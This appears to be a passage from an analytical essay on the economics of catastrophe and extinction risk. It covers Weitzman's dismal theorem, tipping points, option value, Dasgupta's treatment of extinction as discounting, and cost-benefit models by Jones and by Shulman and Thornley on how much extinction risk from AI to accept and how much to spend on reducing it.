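A bound on each person's felicity also does not guarantee a bound on society's total. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's felicity is bounded but there is no upper limit on how risk-averse a person can be. The few most risk-averse people can then drive the total to minus infinity while everyone still has something to consume. With his parameters set to v = 0.1 and θ = 1, this happens once consumption is below 27% of today's level. Limiting how risk-averse people can be would rule out the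 example, but that is again a choice about extremes.

Weitzman replied to his critics in 2011 that infinity was a "side show". He repeated that the finite number replacing it still depends on how the infinity is removed, and the figures for ν support this. In one rough calculation, he valued a statistical life in the United States at about 200 years of income. His fat-tailed distribution gives roughly a 1-in-20 chance of at least 10°C of warming if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 800 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. He calculated that if such warming meant the death of humanity, each person should pay about ten years of income to avoid that risk. He admitted that the calculation had many serious flaws.

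Weitzman thought the standard models erred in the opposite direction. In DICE's damage formula, 10°C of warming lowers output by 19%. If that warming came after two centuries of 2% growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Yet a study he cites found that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that kills within about six hours. He concluded that a policymaker who finds fat and thin tails equally credible should lean towards the policy for fat ones, much as a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance should not toss a coin.

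### Tipping points

So far the argument has treated a catastrophe as a very low level of consumption, but many of the feared events are also hard or impossible to undo. A natural system returns to its old state after a disturbance unless it crosses a tipping point, a boundary that mathematicians call a separatrix. Beyond that boundary it settles into a new state, and removing the original pressure may not bring it back. Nordhaus lists possible cases, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the die-off of the Amazon rainforest and a reversal of ocean circulation in the Atlantic. In *The Economics of Biodiversity*, Dasgupta applies the idea to ecosystems, whose productivity can change in ways that are "both abrupt and long-lasting".

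Data from one side of a threshold show how the system behaves only on that side. The same problem arises, less severely, whenever feedbacks are strong. Millner describes a simple model in which doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks and by 1.2/(1 − f) with them, where f is the strength of the feedbacks. Melting ice is one such feedback, because open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does. The warming is 3°C if f is 0.6, 6°C if f is 0.8, and 12°C if f is 0.9. A modest error in f therefore makes a large difference to the predicted warming, and f itself may change as the planet warms.

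According to Weitzman, atmospheric carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 300 ppm for 800,000 years and had passed 390 ppm by 2011. Before the recent rise, it had never increased by more than 25 ppm in a thousand years, but it then did so in ten. Dasgupta concludes that estimates from the recent past are unreliable for a world at 560 ppm or more. He grants that crossing a tipping point could be good for some places and disastrous for others. He adds that data on the consequences would probably do us little good, because we could gather them only after an irreversible change.

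The Review's chapter on risk has an annex titled *Catastrophes and Ambiguities* (2025). Economists speak of ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown, and some would then give up maximising expected well-being. One alternative is to take several plausible distributions, calculate each policy's expected value under each of them, and evaluate the policy by the lowest. This avoids having to choose a single distribution, but Proposition 4 still applies, because if even one of the distributions makes every policy infinitely bad, every policy is infinitely bad under this rule too.

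### The value of keeping options open

In the same chapter of *The Economics of Biodiversity*, the section "When to Stop Business-as-Usual" comes before "The Value of Keeping Options Open". Economists have a standard way to calculate that value.

Suppose that turning an ecosystem into farmland now brings a gain of 100, with a 10% chance of causing a loss of 800. Converting now is worth 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 20, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose the owner can wait one period, learn whether the loss would occur, and convert only if it would not. The delay reduces the gain to 95. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, so the option value is 85.5 − 20 = 65.5, even without risk aversion.

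Waiting remains the better choice as long as the chance of the loss is above 0.7%. The owner also doesn't need to be certain that the information will arrive. If it doesn't, the owner can still convert for an expected 95 − 80 = 15, so a 7% chance of learning the truth in time is enough to justify waiting.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how two common measures of this benefit are related. The 65.5 is the net advantage of waiting over acting now. The quasi-option value, an older measure, is the value that learning adds once the owner has decided to wait, which here is 85.5 − 15 = 70.5. The OECD makes the same point with the example of a forest, where we can be fairly sure what the cleared land will produce but know much less about the ecological services the forest provides.

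Spending on prevention can be irreversible too, as Traeger points out. The reasoning used to justify preserving the ecosystem can therefore also justify delaying its protection. Suppose a defence costs 100 and would prevent a loss of 800 that has a 20% chance of occurring. Building it now has an expected value of 0.2 × 800 − 100 = 60. If the builders can wait until they know whether they need it, and it would still work fully, waiting has an expected value of 0.2 × (800 − 100) = 140.

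The knowledge may also arrive too late. If the delayed defence can prevent only a fraction f of the loss, waiting is worth 160f − 20, which is less than 60 if f is below a half. Weitzman thinks climate change is like this. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 ppm after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), he compared the problem to turning an ocean liner around in time. He recommended research into geoengineering that could cool the planet quickly, as an emergency measure and not as a replacement for cutting emissions. Such research would create an option that waiting alone does not provide.

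Irreversibility favours caution only when the harm is harder to undo than the spending, or when delay would remove the chance to prevent the harm. Dasgupta thinks the second condition applies to biodiversity. Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Rethinking economics* quotes him as arguing that reversing its decline now "would be significantly less costly than delay".

### Can one justify spending more than Stern proposed?

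At the end of his 2008 paper, Dasgupta says that Stern's proposal amounts to about 2% of the GDP of rich countries each year. Because carbon capture and alternative energy may prove harder to develop than people hope, he thinks one can believe that humanity should spend a lot more, "even while being unable to justify it from formal modelling".

Proposition 4 does not support this belief, because under it spending 20% of GDP ranks equally with spending 2% or nothing. Even a very high but finite saving rate would not settle the matter. The model has only one kind of wealth, so it does not separate cutting emissions from investing in schools and machines, and Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the choice between the two.

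Disappointing technology is a reason to spend more only if something like a tipping point makes the emissions target hard to relax, a premise he leaves unstated in his remark about technology. Suppose that the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and then doubles for every size of cut. If each ton does the same damage, the best response is to cut half as much, and total spending falls by half. If society must stay below a dangerous threshold whatever the cost, the cut stays the same and spending doubles.

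A calculation with finite losses can also justify high spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If η = 2, felicity is −1/C, where C is consumption and its present level is set at 1. In this example, a catastrophe would reduce consumption to a tenth of its present level. The calculation ignores growth and discounting, and assumes that the spending and the catastrophe would last equally long. The catastrophe would reduce felicity by 9 units, while giving up 2% of consumption would reduce it by about 0.02. The spending is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 440. The required reduction is about 1 in 170 for spending 5% of consumption, and about 1 in 80 for 10%.

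Someone who thinks large emission cuts would reduce the danger by several percentage points can therefore reasonably favour spending well above 2%. But nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce it, and someone who expects a much smaller effect can just as reasonably favour Nordhaus's gradual approach. Dasgupta is right that the belief does not require a complete model, but it does require at least a rough estimate of what the money would achieve.

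## Valuing a lower risk of human extinction, including from AI

The catastrophes considered so far leave survivors, though perhaps very poor ones. Dasgupta accounts for human extinction differently, through the time discount rate δ.

### Extinction as a discount rate

Dasgupta relies on a result that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1965. Suppose humanity faces a constant hazard rate, so that its chance of surviving each year is 1/(1 + δ). The probability that humanity survives to enjoy the felicity of year t is then 1/(1 + δ)^t. Weighting each year's felicity by this probability and summing gives W, the same discounted sum as before. Each generation can therefore plan as if humanity were certain to survive, provided it discounts future felicity at the hazard rate. Stern's δ of 0.1% implies a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

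In 1979 Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal used Yaari's argument to derive the formula from a theory of justice. They imagined someone who must choose a policy without knowing which generation she will join, and treats each as equally likely. If humanity faces a constant hazard rate, she too should maximise W.

The result assumes that nothing people do can change the hazard. If a policy can change it, society partly chooses δ. An analyst who used a fixed δ of 0.1% to evaluate a project that lowers the risk of extinction would leave out the project's main benefit.

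### What a one-point reduction is worth

Suppose that felicity is constant at 1 a year, extinction counts as 0, and there is no other reason to discount. If the hazard rate of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years, so the future is worth about 1,000 years of felicity. Suppose there is also a separate danger that will either kill everyone this year or disappear for good. Lowering the probability that it kills everyone by one percentage point is worth 1% of 1,000, or about 10 years of felicity. If the continuing hazard is 1% a year, the future is worth only about 100 years of felicity, and the same reduction is worth about 1 year.

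The philosopher David Thorstad builds on this effect in *High risk, low reward*. He divides the future into centuries, each with value v and extinction risk r. Lowering this century's risk from r to r − f is worth fv/r. Halving it is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even cutting the risk in every future century from 20% to 18% is worth only five-ninths of a century. So people who think the risk of extinction is very high, and likely to stay high, have less reason to regard reducing it as enormously valuable.

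The main exception is a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160 in the text, but his formula and table give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly, because technology will keep creating new dangers and safety measures can themselves be dangerous, such as a device for deflecting asteroids that could also direct one towards Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period by helping to manage the other risks.

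These calculations treat the future risk as known. If the continuing hazard in the first example is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% a year, the future is worth 550 on average, and a one-point reduction is worth 5.5. Using the average hazard, 0.55%, would give only 1.8. The low-hazard case accounts for most of the average value, much as the lowest interest rate comes to determine the discount rate in Weitzman's argument for a declining rate. Reducing the risk can therefore be worth a lot even to pessimists, if they see a moderate chance that the danger will pass. But if the hazard could be anything between 0 and 1%, with equal probability, the average value of the future is infinite. The infinity comes from hazards close to zero that last for ever, and nobody has evidence about those.

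Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a conclusion like Thorstad's by studying impatience. A selfish person discounts the future for the risk of her own death and the risk of extinction. If people care about their descendants as much as themselves and the population is constant, they discount only for the risk of extinction, because births make up for individual deaths. People who come to think extinction more likely therefore become more impatient and, according to Growiec and Prettner, less willing to invest in preventing it.

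They allow a large exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk. Suppose people think the hazard is 0.1% a year, then learn that a new technology has raised it to 1%. A treaty that would permanently remove the extra 0.9 percentage points had no value under the old belief, but it adds about 900 years of felicity under the new one. Acknowledging a danger can therefore greatly strengthen the case for removing it, even though impatience weakens the case for projects that leave the hazard unchanged.

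### Extinction and extreme poverty

The example gave extinction a value of 0 and ordinary life a value of 1. Dasgupta's felicity formula does not justify either number. With η = 2 and consumption at its present level of 1, felicity is −1 a year. If extinction counts as 0, the future is worth about −1,000 at an annual extinction risk of 0.1% and −100 at 1%, so the higher risk looks better.

Dasgupta notes that one can add any constant to felicity without changing how W ranks policies, but this is true only if no policy changes the hazard. Adding a positive constant raises W by that constant times humanity's expected number of remaining years, so a policy that makes humanity last longer gains more than the others, which can change the ranking. To value a lower risk of extinction, then, society has to decide what level of consumption makes life just as good as not existing.

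The infinities in Proposition 4 and the dismal theorem come instead from people who survive with almost nothing, and extinction would end those losses. In Dasgupta's model with a large σ, every policy has a value of minus infinity if humanity might survive indefinitely, whereas immediate extinction has a finite value. Taken literally, the model therefore ranks immediate extinction above every policy, and adding a constant to felicity does not change this. Nordhaus's asteroid example leads to the opposite absurdity. It treats extinction as zero consumption, which makes extinction infinitely bad when η is above 1, even though nobody would be left to have zero consumption. If the future has a finite value, the loss from extinction is also finite, however fat the tails of consumption are.

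Economists usually set the zero by looking at what people pay to avoid a risk of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. He adds a constant, ū, to the usual formula:

U(C) = ū + C^(1−η) / (1−η)

With today's American consumption set at 1, matching the value of a year of life requires ū = 7 if η = 2, which makes felicity zero at 14% of that consumption, about $5,700 a year. If η = 3, it requires ū = 6.5, and felicity is zero at 28%, about $11,000. Billions of people live on less and plainly think their lives worth living. The calibration is therefore a bad guide to the value of a much poorer life, though it may describe how Americans trade money for safety.

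### Responsibility and descendants

Dasgupta gives his own view of extinction in *On Natural Capital* (US edition 2026). In an extract published by Literary Hub, he argues that risks of our own making have "greater moral gravity" than natural ones, such as the kind of event that caused the mass extinction 66 million years ago. We can't be blamed for such an event, but we would be responsible for a risk we could have avoided by behaving differently. His examples are carbon emissions and the destruction of species, both of which he thinks make extinction slightly more likely.

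Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a death the same whatever its cause. Dasgupta's principle would move money towards human-made dangers even where the same sum could save as many lives from natural ones, though he does not say how much extra weight human-made dangers should have. The distinction is also hard to apply to natural dangers that people could prevent, such as an asteroid that society is able to deflect, because failing to prevent them is a choice.

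His second argument concerns the people alive now. Utilitarians measure the loss from extinction by the well-being of everyone who will never exist, which Dasgupta finds rather cold. He prefers an idea from *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell's book about nuclear war. Schell thought that if we discovered that nobody would come after us, our own lives would lose some of their value. An artist, for instance, relies on later generations to give the work a lasting life.

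Most people do not create great art, so Dasgupta extends the argument to family stories, rituals and values. Parents pass these on for their children's good, but also because they want the traditions themselves to survive. He therefore rejects the old complaint, which he finds in Alexander Herzen and Immanuel Kant, that each generation works for later ones and gets nothing back, and writes that our descendants are "not outside us either".

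This part of the loss depends much less on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. In the earlier example, raising the continuing hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year lowers the value of the future by 90%. It also lowers what is at stake for someone who hopes her family's traditions will last another 60 years, but by less, because the chance that humanity survives that long falls only from 94% to 55%. Thorstad's argument is therefore weaker against this reason for preventing extinction.

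### AI: growth against survival

Dasgupta is connected to research on AI risk through the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he co-founded and which studies AI along with biological and environmental dangers. However, CSER's *About us* page credits the astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price with starting the centre, and does not name him. His advice to a Cambridge project on extreme technological risk concerned biodiversity loss, according to a transcript from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Weitzman mentioned runaway computer systems in 2009 as one of several dangers that might be comparable to extreme climate change, but his analysis was about the climate, and other people have made the applications to AI.

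Jones asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In one version, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone immediately. He assumes that people discount the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and that 1% of the population dies each year from other causes. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

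| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

An η above 1 limits how much growth can be worth. With η = 2, felicity is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at its present level, infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most 1 in 7. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of the gap between 6 and 7, in present value, which lowers the limit to 1 in 14. With the same growth and η = 3, the limit is 1 in 39. When η is 1 or less, felicity has no upper limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion that Jones finds unappealing.

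Dasgupta argued for an η of 2 to 3 on grounds of fairness between generations. An η in that range also makes society cautious about gambling on AI, if the value of a year of life today stays the same. A higher η lowers the acceptable risk from AI, whereas in the debate over discounting it could favour either more or less spending on the future.

The size of the danger can matter as much as η. Jones also considers an AI that adds 1% to the risk of extinction for every year of 10% growth. Society should then keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With η = 1, society would use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With η = 2, it would use the AI for four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption.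 It is already worth more than that under all of these values of η, so society should never use the AI.

The last column of the table shows that the case for caution depends on AI only raising consumption. If AI also halves mortality, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, and society should accept a risk of more than one in four even with η = 3. The limit on felicity does not cap the gain from longer lives, because each extra year has its full value. If society discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in the version with infinite consumption.

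These high figures depend on counting years of life regardless of whose they are. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that many people would disagree. Anyone who accepts Dasgupta's point about descendants has a reason to disagree, because most families and traditions would survive the death of 10% of the population. Jones adds that it may be best to delay AI while research makes it safer, in which case waiting has option value.

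### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks what they should pay to reduce the danger. He starts with the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and each full year of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk. With η = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting a future population as large as today's raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

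Jones then varied the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period in 10 million simulations. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the cases. If the baseline risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, society should spend nothing, because even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected loss.

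A risk of 1% is low compared with many AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The assumption about effectiveness has much less support, because nobody knows whether spending a year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or whether safety research could use such sums well. The calculation makes a strong case for finding out, but the 15.8% figure is too uncertain to serve as more than an illustration.

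Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics) to get a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.

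They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting it for ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

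The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The programme would break even at about 0.06 points, so the conclusion holds even if their estimate is somewhat too high. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. Using the same cautious values, that spending would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. A small programme of AI safety research is therefore much easier to justify than the spending in Jones's baseline.

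Neither calculation needs to put any value on future generations, so Thorstad's argument about a short future does little to weaken them. Shulman and Thornley also avoid relying on the value of future people because, if it were overwhelming, governments would have to impose sacrifices that voters would reject. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the politician Andrew Leigh said that governments are still likely to spend too little on extinction risks because many of the benefits go to other countries and to people not yet born.

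The value of removing one danger depends on which others are also removed. Suppose that AI and pandemics each contribute 0.45 percentage points to a yearly extinction hazard of 1%, and other dangers contribute 0.1. Removing either AI or pandemic risk raises humanity's expected future from 100 years to about 182. Removing both raises it to 1,000, so the second success adds ten times as many years as the first. However, paying for one project makes the next less attractive, because people have less consumption left to give up. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work Jones cites, concluded in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society should not judge such projects one at a time.
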